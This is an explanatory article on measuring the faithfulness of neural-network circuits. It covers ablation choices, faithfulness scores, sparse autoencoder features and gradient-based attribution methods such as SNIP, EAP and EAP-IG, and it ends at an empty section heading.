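# Measuring circuit faithfulness when gradient-based pruning is applied to activations and sparse autoencoder features

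## Circuits, activations and sparse autoencoders

Circuit faithfulness measures how well a small part of a neural network reproduces a behaviour of the whole network. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a network's behaviour by its internal computations. A researcher picks a behaviour, proposes a few of the network's parts as its source, switches off the rest and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

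Finding the parts of a circuit by hand takes a long time. Engineers already had methods for a similar task, pruning, which makes a network smaller and cheaper by removing parts while leaving its output nearly unchanged. Many pruning methods use gradients, the derivatives also used in training, to estimate which parts matter least. Interpretability researchers have since used these methods to find the parts that produce an activation, a value inside the network, rather than its output. They have also used them to find circuits built from the features of a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits activations into pieces that people can interpret more easily.

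### Networks as graphs

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from earlier layers and passes on a new list. These internal numbers are called activations, and a neuron is one position in such a list. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied the image network InceptionV1 neuron by neuron. Each neuron in that network multiplies earlier activations by fixed weights and adds the products. An operation called ReLU then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The network is therefore a graph with neurons as nodes and weights as edges.

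Researchers were able to interpret parts of that graph. One neuron in the middle of InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond more to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Because an image network applies the same detector at every place in the picture, the link between two neurons is a small grid of weights, called a convolution kernel, rather than a single weight.

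Language models mostly use a different design, the transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector for each token position, the residual stream. Every layer adds two things to it:

residual stream after layer *i* = residual stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel and carry information from one token position to another. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the stream's vector into a larger set of neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each and projects the result back to the original size. The model converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

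This picture comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). It suits the study of circuits because the residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can remove one component's contribution and leave the other terms in place. It also makes the graph dense, since any component can take input from any earlier one.

### Circuits, units, targets and budgets

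A circuit is a subset of a model's units that researchers claim produces a given behaviour or activation. A unit is whatever the researcher chooses to build the circuit from. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) uses the kernels of image networks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses single MLP neurons and counts the same neuron at two token positions as two units. Other researchers use the edges between components as units.

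*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. It adds that what counts as a circuit therefore depends on how researchers draw the graph, select the edges and measure the recovery. Two papers can both report "the circuit" for a task and mean quite different kinds of object.

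The target is the quantity that the circuit has to preserve. It is usually a score computed from the model's output, but it can also be an internal value. Hamblin and colleagues wrote an internal target as *f*(x) = *F*(x) · *d*, where *F*(x) is the vector of a layer's activations for the image x, and *d* is a direction in that activation space. The dot product is a single number that measures how strongly the image activates that direction. If *d* picks out one neuron, the target is that neuron's activation.

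The budget is the number or share of units that a circuit may contain. Without one, the problem is trivial because the full network is perfectly faithful to itself. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and there are about 3 × 10²⁸ ways to choose 26 of them. Testing every combination is infeasible, so each unit's importance is estimated from gradients. Hamblin and colleagues also forbade any retraining after pruning. Every parameter either keeps its original value or becomes zero, so the circuit has to exist in the network already.

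### A task and three ways to remove a unit

Subject-verb agreement is a simple task that illustrates these ideas. Given the beginning of a sentence, the model has to continue with a verb that matches the subject in number, such as "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". These two beginnings can serve as a clean and a corrupted input because they differ only in the subject's number, which determines the correct verb. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2025) adapts four versions of the task from earlier linguistic data. The harder versions include distracting nouns. For example, "The athlete that the managers like" has to continue with "does", although the nearest noun is plural.

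The usual target is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct word minus the logit of the wrong one. For the clean input "The parents", it is logit("are") − logit("is"). It equals the log of the ratio of the two probabilities, so a difference of 2 means that the model gives "are" about seven times the probability of "is". The difference doesn't depend on the logits of any other words, so a circuit can preserve it exactly even if "were" becomes the most probable next word.

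Ablating a unit means replacing its value to remove the information it carries, then letting the rest of the model compute as usual. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 on the clean input "The parents", 1 on "The parent", and 3 on average over the dataset. To ablate it on the clean input, a researcher can set it to 0, to its value on "The parent" (1), or to its average (3).

- **Zero.** The neuron goes from 5 to 0. This is easy to do and needs no second input, but zero is an arbitrary value. Later layers may depend on the neuron's usual level as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.
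- **The mean.** The neuron goes from 5 to 3. This removes what varies across the dataset and keeps what is constant. Here the number of the subject disappears, while anything the neuron encodes about every sentence alike survives.
- **The value from the corrupted input.** The neuron goes from 5 to 1, its value on "The parent". It now carries evidence for the wrong verb, which is more than the absence of evidence for the right one.

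The last of these methods takes three runs of the model: one on the clean input, one on the corrupted input, and one with the chosen activation copied from one run into the other. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that the choice among the three methods can change which circuit a search recovers and that it alters the faithfulness score.

In the other standard task, indirect object identification (IOI), a model must complete a sentence like "After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a drink to" with "Mary". The target is the logit of the name that occurs once minus the logit of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues measured an average logit difference of 3.56 in GPT-2 small across 100,000 such sentences, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

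Wang and colleagues also found a problem with mean ablation in their work on IOI. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences still carries the information that a name occurs twice, which the task depends on. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar but removed the repetition.

### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers ablate every unit outside it and measure the target on what is left. The raw number means little by itself, so Marks and colleagues place it on a scale between the fully ablated model and the full one:

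faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

Suppose the average logit difference is 4.0 in the full model, 1.0 with every unit ablated and 3.4 with only the circuit intact. Faithfulness is then (3.4 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.8. Without subtracting the baseline, the score would be 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, and an empty circuit would score 0.25. Wang and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. They reported that their IOI circuit fell 0.46 short of the full model's 3.56 and so reached 87% of its performance. This figure is not on the same scale as later scores that subtract a baseline.

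A high score means that the circuit is sufficient for the target under the chosen ablation, but the model may also use other units. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary model that contains two identical circuits in parallel, either of which can do the task alone. Each circuit would pass as faithful even though it leaves out the other. They found something similar in GPT-2 small: when they ablated all the heads that copy the right name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying.

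Completeness is the name for the missing property, and the test for it reverses the ablation. Researchers now ablate the circuit and keep everything else:

removal score = (score without the circuit − fully ablated score) / (full model score − fully ablated score)

If the logit difference in the example above drops to 1.3 without the circuit, the removal score is (1.3 − 1.0) / (4.0 − 1.0) = 0.1. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a removal score of 0. Many papers, including those by Marks and Arora and their colleagues, label the removal score "completeness", which is confusing because a low score is good. Wang and colleagues had set a harder test, which requires the circuit and the full model to stay close to each other when any subset of the circuit's units is removed from both. Using a targeted search, they found subsets for which their own IOI circuit failed badly.

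### From neurons to sparse autoencoder features

A circuit explains a network's behavior only if its units are interpretable. But in InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They called such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. They explained polysemantic neurons by superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction that spans many neurons. A space of *n* dimensions can hold only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Researchers at Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

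A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It rewrites an activation vector x as

x = Σ *f*ᵢ(x) **v**ᵢ + **b** + error(x)

Each **v**ᵢ is a fixed direction from a dictionary, each *f*ᵢ(x) is a coefficient that measures how strongly that direction is present on this input, and **b** is a constant vector. A direction together with its coefficient is an SAE feature, which many papers call a "latent". The dictionary has many more directions than the activation has dimensions. Marks and colleagues used 64 times as many for one small model and 8 times as many for a larger one.

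Only a few coefficients should be nonzero on any one input, since otherwise the rewriting would be no easier to read than the original. The SAE computes a raw value *a*ᵢ for every feature, then applies a rule that sets most of them to zero. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three common rules. The table applies them to four made-up raw values (3.0, 1.2, 0.4 and −1.0).

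| Rule | What it keeps | Resulting coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | every positive value | 3.0, 1.2, 0.4, 0 |
| TopK, with *k* = 2 | the *k* largest values | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 |
| JumpReLU, with thresholds 1.0, 1.5, 0.3 and 0.5 | values above the feature's own learned threshold | 3.0, 0, 0.4, 0 |

ReLU alone leaves too many coefficients active, so training adds a penalty on their total size. This penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large. TopK fixes the number of active features directly, so it needs no penalty. JumpReLU lets the number vary between inputs without shrinking the coefficients it keeps, but its step has no useful gradient, so training has to approximate one.

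The error term is the part of x that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If researchers keep it, the equation is exact and inserting the SAE into the model changes nothing, but if they drop it, the model runs on an approximation. Training makes the error small, but a small error can still matter if it points in a direction that later layers depend on.

Researchers now disagree about how much SAEs are needed. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis, and that polysemantic neurons can arise without it. Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) and withdrew the earlier article's well-known reading of InceptionV1. Cammarata estimates that in one open language model about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.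 The estimate is preliminary and depends on the threshold for what counts as one job. A companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also describes neurons as sparse and predictable units.

Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) looked at what a neuron contributes to the output instead of what makes it fire. They found that a neuron made two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. One neuron promotes the token "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a gospel, so it looks polysemantic if judged only by what makes it fire.

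Circuits made of neurons may be large even if the neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) counted how many neurons are needed on each token to keep the predictions of 23 open models almost unchanged. In larger models, this was a smaller share of the neurons but a greater number, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest. However, Arora and colleagues found that on subject-verb agreement, circuits of MLP neurons were about as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features. The case for SAE features as the default unit is therefore weaker than it was in 2023, and comparing the two requires measuring faithfulness at a stated budget.

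SAE features can be the units of a circuit or its target. They can serve as units because the equation places every coefficient and the error term in the model's graph, where researchers can score and ablate them like neurons. The target is then usually still the model's output, and researchers look for the features the model needs, for example, to prefer "are" to "is". When a feature is the target, they look for what activates it earlier in the network. A plural-noun feature, for instance, may be active on "The parents" because of heads, neurons, kernels or earlier-layer features. The faithfulness formula is the same, except that the feature's coefficient replaces the logit difference.

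## Estimating the effect of a removal from gradients

The most direct way to find the units that matter for a target is to ablate each one separately and record how much the target changes. For a network with *m* units, this takes *m* + 1 runs per input, one with the network intact and one for each ablated unit. Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) ruled this out for weights in *SNIP*, since networks usually have millions of them. There are fewer edges between whole components, but Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) counted 32,491 in GPT-2 small in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, so testing each edge on 1,000 inputs would take more than 32 million runs.

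Estimating the effect of a removal from gradients takes much less compute. One backward pass, the same computation that training uses, gives the derivative of the target with respect to every weight and activation.

### One formula behind three scores

Suppose a unit has the value *a* and ablation would change it to *a*′. If the target *y* depends smoothly on *a*, Taylor's theorem gives

*y*(*a*′) = *y*(*a*) + (*a*′ − *a*) · *y*′(*a*) + ½ (*a*′ − *a*)² · *y*″(ξ)

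where *y*′ and *y*″ are the first and second derivatives and ξ is some point between *a* and *a*′. Dropping the last term leaves the first-order estimate:

change in target ≈ (ablated value − original value) × derivative of the target

The neuron in the earlier agreement example had an activation of 5 on "The parents", 1 on "The parent" and 3 on average. If the derivative of the logit difference with respect to this neuron is 0.2, the estimated change is −1.0 for zero ablation, −0.4 for mean ablation and −0.8 for replacement with the corrupted value. For a unit whose value is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the estimate is the dot product of the gradient and the change in the vector.

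Three well-known scores follow from this formula. They differ only in the unit and in the value that replaces it.

| Score | Unit | Ablated value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | weight *w* | 0 | absolute value of *w* × ∂*y*/∂*w* |
| ActGrad | activation *a* | 0 | absolute value of *a* × ∂*y*/∂*a* |
| Attribution patching | activation *a* | *a*′, its value on the corrupted input | (*a*′ − *a*) × ∂*y*/∂*a* |

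Lee and colleagues derived the first score differently. They multiplied each weight *w* by a mask number *c*, equal to 1 if the weight is present and 0 if it is removed. The true effect of a removal is the difference in the training loss *L* between *c* = 1 and *c* = 0. They approximated this difference by letting *c* vary continuously and taking the derivative of *L* at *c* = 1, which by the chain rule equals *w* × ∂*L*/∂*w*. They used the loss and aimed to prune networks before training, but the formula works equally well for a logit difference or an internal activation.

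Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016) first derived ActGrad from the Taylor expansion in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, where they used it to remove whole feature maps. A feature map holds one neuron's activations at every position in the image. They averaged the products over all positions and then took the absolute value. Hamblin and colleagues, who named the score, took the absolute value at each position first, so that positive and negative effects could not cancel. They also pointed out that ActGrad is SNIP applied to activations.

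The absolute value matters because a unit that lowers the target is still part of how the network computes it. Ranking by signed score would leave such units out, even though the resulting circuits would perform well.

Attribution patching needs a metric whose gradient is not zero before anything is ablated. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the ablated model's output probabilities are from the original ones. It is at its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero and every unit scores zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) therefore uses task scores such as the logit difference.

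### Why FORCE recomputes the scores

All three scores estimate the effect of removing one unit from an otherwise intact network. But a circuit search removes almost everything, and each removal changes the activations and gradients of the units that remain. A weight that mattered little in the full network may become essential once its neighbours are removed.

de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, responded with FORCE, which prunes in rounds:

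1. Start with all *m* weights and choose a final number *k* and a number of rounds *T*.
2. Compute the gradients in the network as it currently stands, with the masked weights at zero.
3. Score every weight by the absolute value of its original value times its current gradient.
4. Keep the highest-scoring weights and set the rest to zero. In round *t*, the number to keep is *m*^(1 − *t*/*T*) × *k*^(*t*/*T*).
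5. Return to step 2 until *k* weights remain.

With 10,000 weights, a final budget of 100 and ten rounds, each round keeps about 63% as many weights as the previous one. A weight set to zero can still have a gradient, and because its score uses its original value, it can return in a later round. The method needs *T* forward and *T* backward passes per batch of inputs, while SNIP needs one of each.

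When de Jorge and colleagues removed more than about 95% of the weights from untrained image networks, pruning by one-shot scores often did worse than random pruning. With repeated scoring, they could remove up to 99.5% of the weights and still train the network. These results concern trainability, whereas a circuit has to preserve a target without retraining. Hamblin and colleagues warned that FORCE, a repeated-scoring method, looks for weights to which the pruned network is sensitive, which is a different goal from preserving a target, and that errors may build up from round to round. They saw no clear advantage from FORCE on internal targets.

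### Edge attribution patching

Syed and colleagues extended attribution patching to the edges of a transformer. Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can replace what one component *u* contributes to a later component *v* and leave its contributions to all other components alone. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of that replacement as

score(*u* → *v*) = (output of *u* on corrupted input − output of *u* on clean input) · ∂*y*/∂(input of *v*)

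The algorithm is short:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store every component's output.
2. Run it on the clean input and store the outputs again.
3. Run one backward pass from the target on the clean input and store the derivative at every component's input.
4. Compute the dot product for every edge.
5. Average the scores over many input pairs, rank the edges by absolute value and keep the top *k*.

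This takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, however many edges the model has.

Syed and colleagues tested how well EAP recovered circuits that researchers had already found by hand. Averaged over three tasks, it beat ACDC, an automated method that actually performs the ablations. But in a small model that completes Python documentation, EAP's scores for individual edges explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were about twice as large as those effects. EAP was therefore better at sorting edges into important and unimportant than at measuring the effect of removing them.

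### Curvature, saturation and units that act together

The errors come from curvature, which a first-order estimate ignores. Let *y* = *a*², and suppose ablation takes *a* from 1 to 0. The derivative at 1 is 2, so the estimate is −2, but the true change is −1. The second-order term, ½ × 1² × 2 = 1, accounts for the difference. Syed and colleagues saw such curvature when they moved their most extreme edges gradually from the clean to the corrupted value. The target changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so its initial slope exaggerated the total change.

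Saturation occurs when the target is flat at the starting point. Let *y* = min(1, *a*), with *a* = 2. The derivative is zero, so the estimate is zero, although ablating *a* to 0 takes *y* from 1 to 0. Attention heads often behave this way. The softmax function converts a head's raw scores into weights that add up to 1, and once nearly all the weight is on one token, a small change in the raw scores barely changes the weights. *AtP* (2024) addresses this by recomputing the softmax exactly with the patched values and using gradients only for the steps after it. The same paper describes how a unit's positive and negative effects through different routes can cancel in the gradient, and it addresses this by randomly dropping some of these routes during the backward pass.

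The remaining source of error would persist even if every estimate were exact. Let

*y* = min(1, *a*₁ + *a*₂), with *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 1

The sum is 2, well inside the flat region, so both derivatives and both gradient scores are zero. These scores are correct for single removals, since without *a*₁ the sum is still 1 and *y* stays at 1. But removing both units takes *y* from 1 to 0. A search that ablated each unit separately would discard both, as a gradient search would.

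Researchers first used integrated gradients to find which parts of an input matter. The technique averages the derivative along a path instead of taking it at one end. If both units shrink together, so that *a*₁ = *a*₂ = *t* as *t* falls from 1 to 0, then *y* = min(1, 2*t*). The derivative with respect to either unit is 0 while *t* is above 0.5 and 1 once it is below, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change in each unit, −1, gives an estimated change in *y* of −0.5 per unit. Each unit therefore gets an importance of 0.5, and the two estimated changes add up to the full drop of 1.

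The result depends on the path. If *a*₁ shrinks alone while *a*₂ stays at 1, the sum never falls below 1, so the derivative is zero along the whole path and integrating it still gives zero. Integrating along one unit's own path corrects for saturation and curvature in that unit's effect, but it doesn't capture the joint effect of two units.

Scores can also be too high when units act jointly. If *y* = *a*₁ × *a*₂ and both units equal 1, removing either one lowers *y* by 1, so their individual scores add up to 2, even though removing both lowers *y* by only 1. The joint path again gives each unit a score of 0.5.

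### EAP with integrated gradients

EAP-IG applies this idea to edges. Hanna and colleagues blend the clean and corrupted inputs, which is possible because the model first turns every token into a vector of numbers, and let all the activations change together as a result:

1. Run the model on the corrupted input and store the outputs of all components.
2. For each *k* from 1 to *m*, where *m* is now the number of steps, build an input that is *k*/*m* clean and the rest corrupted. Run the model forward and backward on it, and store the derivative at every component's input. The last of these inputs is the clean one, which also supplies the clean outputs.
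3. Average the *m* derivatives for each component.
4. Multiply them by the same output differences as in EAP.
5. Build the circuit backwards from the output, each time adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit.

The method takes *m* + 1 forward and *m* backward passes per pair. With *m* = 1, it gives the same scores as EAP. Hanna and colleagues chose *m* = 5, which makes it about five times slower than EAP. The KL divergence can serve as the target because the blended inputs differ from the clean one, which gives it usable gradients at those inputs.

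They compared the faithfulness of the two methods' circuits on six tasks in GPT-2 small, with the score on the corrupted input as the baseline. EAP-IG's gain over EAP varied widely by task, from around 0.1 for small circuits on Greater-Than, in which the model completes a span of years with a later year, to at least 0.2 when the model had to name the country that a capital belongs to. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits had zero faithfulness below 1,000 edges because EAP scored the edge from the input to the first MLP too low. The task requires that edge, and EAP-IG didn't make the same mistake. On IOI, however, both methods levelled off near 0.6, while circuits built from exact single-edge ablations soon passed 0.8.

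Hanna and colleagues found that EAP-IG's scores correlated with the exact effects at above 0.8 on every task, better than EAP's, but its errors were hardly smaller. Over all edges, EAP's ranking was closer to the exact one. EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges, but getting a few critical edges right was enough to make a large difference to faithfulness.

On five of the six tasks, averaging the gradients at just the clean and corrupted inputs worked about as well as integrating carefully between them. This shortcut also gives the right answer in the two-unit example, since the derivative is 0 at one end and 1 at the other.

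Gradient-based scores can also find more faithful circuits than exact single-edge scores do. In a task where the model had to name a word's category, such as "gems" for "diamonds", EAP-IG with the KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while circuits from exact ablation were much less faithful. Interactions between edges could explain this. Hanna and colleagues raised a less welcome possibility, that the circuit scored well because it left out heads that push the model away from the right answer.

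### Accuracy since 2025

Later work addresses each error separately. *EAP-GP* (2025) targets saturation, and its advantage is largest for very small circuits. On one task, with 0.8% of the edges kept, faithfulness was 44% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 83% for EAP-GP. With 3.2% kept, it was 87%, 92% and 94% respectively, and on some other tasks EAP-IG was slightly ahead of EAP-GP at that size. A method's measured advantage can therefore be large or marginal depending on the share of edges kept.

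*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrects for curvature. It scores all attention heads with little compute, flags those whose estimates look unreliable, and adds the second-order term only for these. It calculates this term with a Hessian-vector product, which avoids computing every second derivative in the model. The correction would be exact for *y* = *a*². It would do nothing for *y* = min(1, *a*) at *a* = 2, where the first and second derivatives are both zero, so this kind of correction can't be relied on where the target is completely flat.

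EAP-IG also has a flaw of its own, which *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) analyses. The method weights every step along the path equally, even if a unit's activation barely changes in some steps and jumps in others. Suppose the blended input goes from *x* = 0 to *x* = 1. One unit has activation *x*² and adds the square of its activation to the target, so its true contribution is 1. Another has activation *x* and adds 0.8 times its activation, so its true contribution is 0.8. EAP-IG estimates these contributions as 0.67 and 0.8, which reverses their order.

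Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the amount the activation moved in that step. The result is called conductance, and in the example it is 1 and 0.8. They proved that conductance always ranks units correctly when the units' contributions simply add up, and that EAP-IG's score does not. In practice, CEAP's circuits were about as faithful as EAP-IG's. The benefit was in stability, since the circuits CEAP found on different samples of 1,000 inputs overlapped with each other at least as much as EAP-IG's did.

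### How much the scores vary

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) made stability a concern in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They computed exact effects for every edge of GPT-2 small on individual inputs and found that an edge's effect typically varied between inputs by about half its mean. With EAP, the variation often exceeded the mean. Because even the exact effects vary, part of this variation comes from the model, and a better estimator can't remove it. Averaging over many inputs reduces the variation, but edges with nearly equal scores can still change order at the cut-off.

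Méloux and colleagues drew 100 resampled datasets for each task, used each one to search for a circuit, and compared the circuits by the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average index was 0.56 across three models and three tasks. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

The method's settings mattered at least as much. On Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG produced circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Yet the circuits' predictions differed from the full model's on similar shares of inputs, 20% and 19%. Circuits this small exaggerate the instability because each edge has a large effect on the Jaccard index, but the example also shows that circuits with similar error rates can contain mostly different edges.

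The two studies differ on the effect of wording. Méloux and colleagues got fairly stable circuits from paraphrased prompts, with an average index of 0.80. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for individual agreement sentences in GPT-2 small fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. These results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement task and compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, which can hide differences between single sentences.

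### Ranking units without corrupted inputs

One recent method does away with the corrupted input when it scores units. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, argue that the choice of corrupted input influences which circuit a search recovers, and that paraphrases can take its place. Their Spectral Circuit Analysis works as follows:

1. Take 100 examples of a task and write five paraphrases of each.
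2. Compute the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the model's weights for each paraphrase, and average the five gradients for each example.
3. Divide the weights into blocks, one for the attention heads and one for the MLP in every layer.
4. In each block, apply a singular value decomposition, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for most of the 100 gradients. Keep enough directions to cover 95% of their total squared size.
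5. Score each unit by its share of these directions, adjusted for its number of weights, times a measure of how well the block's 100 gradients agree in direction.

This requires 500 forward and 500 backward passes per task. The result ranks units by how consistently the task's gradients involve them. Unlike the Taylor scores, it does not estimate the effect of any particular ablation, because its calculation uses no ablated values.

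Zhang and colleagues report that, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, their method ranks heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG do, and better among the top ten heads on four of the tasks. On IOI, the method's top ten heads all belong to the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found by hand, as do EAP-IG's. Ranking heads by the size or the direction of the same gradients worked less well, so the decomposition does help.

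The comparison covers only attention heads, although the method also ranks MLP units, and the evaluation still uses corrupted inputs. The paper also describes this evaluation inconsistently, in one place as corrupting the top-ranked heads in a clean run and in another as restoring them in a corrupted run. Corrupting them would test whether the behaviour depends on those heads, while restoring them would test whether they are enough to produce it, so we can't yet read the curves as faithfulness scores.

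## Making an internal activation the target

Hamblin and colleagues replaced the training loss *L* in the pruning scores with an internal activation *f*(x), leaving the scores otherwise unchanged. The scores then rank units by how much they affect that activation, regardless of their effect on the model's output.

A network with three units shows the difference. Let *a* = *b* = *c* = 1, and let

*f* = 2*a* + 0.1*b*

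output = *f* + 5*c*

Each unit's score is its value times the derivative of the target:

| Unit | Score when the target is the output | Score when the target is *f* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 2 |
| *b* | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| *c* | 5 | 0 |

If only one unit can be kept, a search that targets the output keeps *c*. This preserves 5 of the output's 7.1, about 70%, but *f* falls to zero. A search that targets *f* keeps *a*, which preserves 2 of *f*'s 2.1, about 95%. Pruning to preserve the output can therefore remove every unit that contributes to the activation a researcher wants to explain.

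Hamblin and colleagues stated the goal as a minimisation. Among all circuits within the budget, they wanted the one with the smallest value of

Σ |*f*(xᵢ) − *f̂*(xᵢ)|

where *f̂* is the activation that the circuit produces and the sum runs over a set of images. They solved an easier problem instead and kept the units with the highest scores. In the example above, the two problems have the same solution because each unit contributes separately, but the solutions can differ when units act jointly.

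### From a map of activations to one number

A gradient score needs a target that is a single number for each input, but a filter in an image network (all the kernels that feed one neuron) produces a whole feature map. Suppose a map contains 3, −2, 0 and 0. Summing these values gives a single number, 1, but a unit that pushes the 3 up and the −2 down by equal amounts would leave the sum unchanged and score zero.

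Hamblin and colleagues summarized the map in two other ways. To preserve a filter's behaviour in general, they summed the absolute values, which gives 5 here and counts units' effects at both positions. To explain a strong response to particular images, they used only the highest activation, which is 3.

The dot product of a language model's activations with a direction *d* gives one number per token, so a researcher has to choose which tokens to include. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, summed the dot products over all the prompt tokens for some targets and over the response tokens for others.

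To combine scores across images, Hamblin and colleagues took the absolute value for each image and summed them. A unit that raises *f* by 1 on one image and lowers it by 1 on another therefore scores 2, whereas averaging the signed scores would give 0. A broad sample of images leads to a circuit for the filter as a whole, while a narrow one leads to what they call a subcircuit, which accounts for the filter's response to those images only.

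Units that can't affect *f* have a derivative of zero, so gradient scores exclude them automatically, as they exclude *c* in the example. Other scores need an explicit rule. One of Hamblin and colleagues' baselines ranked kernels by the average size of their weights. This would have selected kernels with large weights in layers after the target, so they set the scores of all kernels in those layers to zero. They also counted the budget as a share of the kernels that can affect the target, so a 10% budget contains far fewer kernels for a filter in an early layer than for one in a late layer.

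Scores can be systematically higher in one layer than in another, either because that layer matters more or because gradients grow or shrink as they pass back through the network. Hamblin and colleagues tried rescaling the scores to run from 0 to 1 within each layer before ranking them. Rescaling preserved some filters better and others worse. In a test on 20 filters, it also reduced the share of the first layer's kernels included in the circuits from nearly all to roughly 35% to 60%. A finding about which layers a circuit uses may therefore depend on how the researcher scaled the scores.

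### Circuits for filters in image networks

Hamblin and colleagues tested the method on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception and ResNet18, four networks that classify photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet dataset. They added a second version of AlexNet, which they had trained further with a penalty that pushes whole kernels towards zero. In each network they picked 60 random filters from the third convolutional layer onwards, so that every circuit would span several layers. For each filter, they

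1. scored the kernels on 2,000 images, two per category;
2. built circuits of 13 sizes, from 99% down to 0.1% of the relevant kernels;
3. ran the images through each circuit and computed the absolute correlation between the filter's activations in the circuit and in the full network.

They compared ActGrad, SNIP and FORCE with the weight-size baseline and with random pruning. The three gradient scores did about equally well, with ActGrad slightly ahead in places. All three beat the weight-size baseline, even in the sparser AlexNet, where large weights should be a better guide to importance. This supports substituting *f* for *L*. A weight's size reflects its importance to the network's whole task, and some large kernels matter little for a particular filter because they reach it only through a weak connection.

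The test was lenient in two ways. Correlation ignores changes of scale, so a circuit that halved every activation would still score 1. Hamblin and colleagues also used the same 2,000 images to find the circuits and to test them, so the test doesn't show how well the circuits would do on new images.

Results varied widely between filters, which the medians don't show. Hamblin and colleagues extracted ActGrad circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the sparser AlexNet, every filter's correlation stayed above 0.99 when they kept half of its relevant kernels. This was easier to achieve because the extra training had already pushed about 40% of the kernels in those layers close to zero. When they kept 20% or less, some filters degraded quickly, while a few held up even at 0.1%.

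Many of the smallest circuits failed because they had no path left from the image to the target filter. Kernels are ranked separately, so the highest-scoring ones may not connect. In the sparser AlexNet, 5.7% of circuits were disconnected when they kept 1% of the kernels, 29.8% at 0.5%, and 80.7% at 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues gave disconnected circuits a correlation of zero.

Connected circuits can also contain dead ends, which are kernels with no route back to the image or forward to the target. Removing them makes the circuit smaller without changing its function, so its nominal size overstates how many kernels affect the target. Each filter's bias, a fixed number it adds, also remains after all of its kernels are removed. Removing these leftover biases made a difference only in circuits with less than 10% of the kernels, and the difference was usually small.

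The best example of a small circuit is the one for filter 56 in AlexNet's third convolutional layer. Hamblin and colleagues kept only 13 of the 12,864 kernels before it, about 0.1%, and the filter's activations remained highly correlated with the originals. The whole circuit fits in one diagram. Its strongest connections seem to detect a magenta dot at the middle right of the filter's field of view. An image optimised to activate the filter in the full network looks much more complicated and would suggest a more complex function. Hamblin and colleagues chose this filter as an illustration, and most filters need a larger share of their kernels.

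### Several circuits behind one activation

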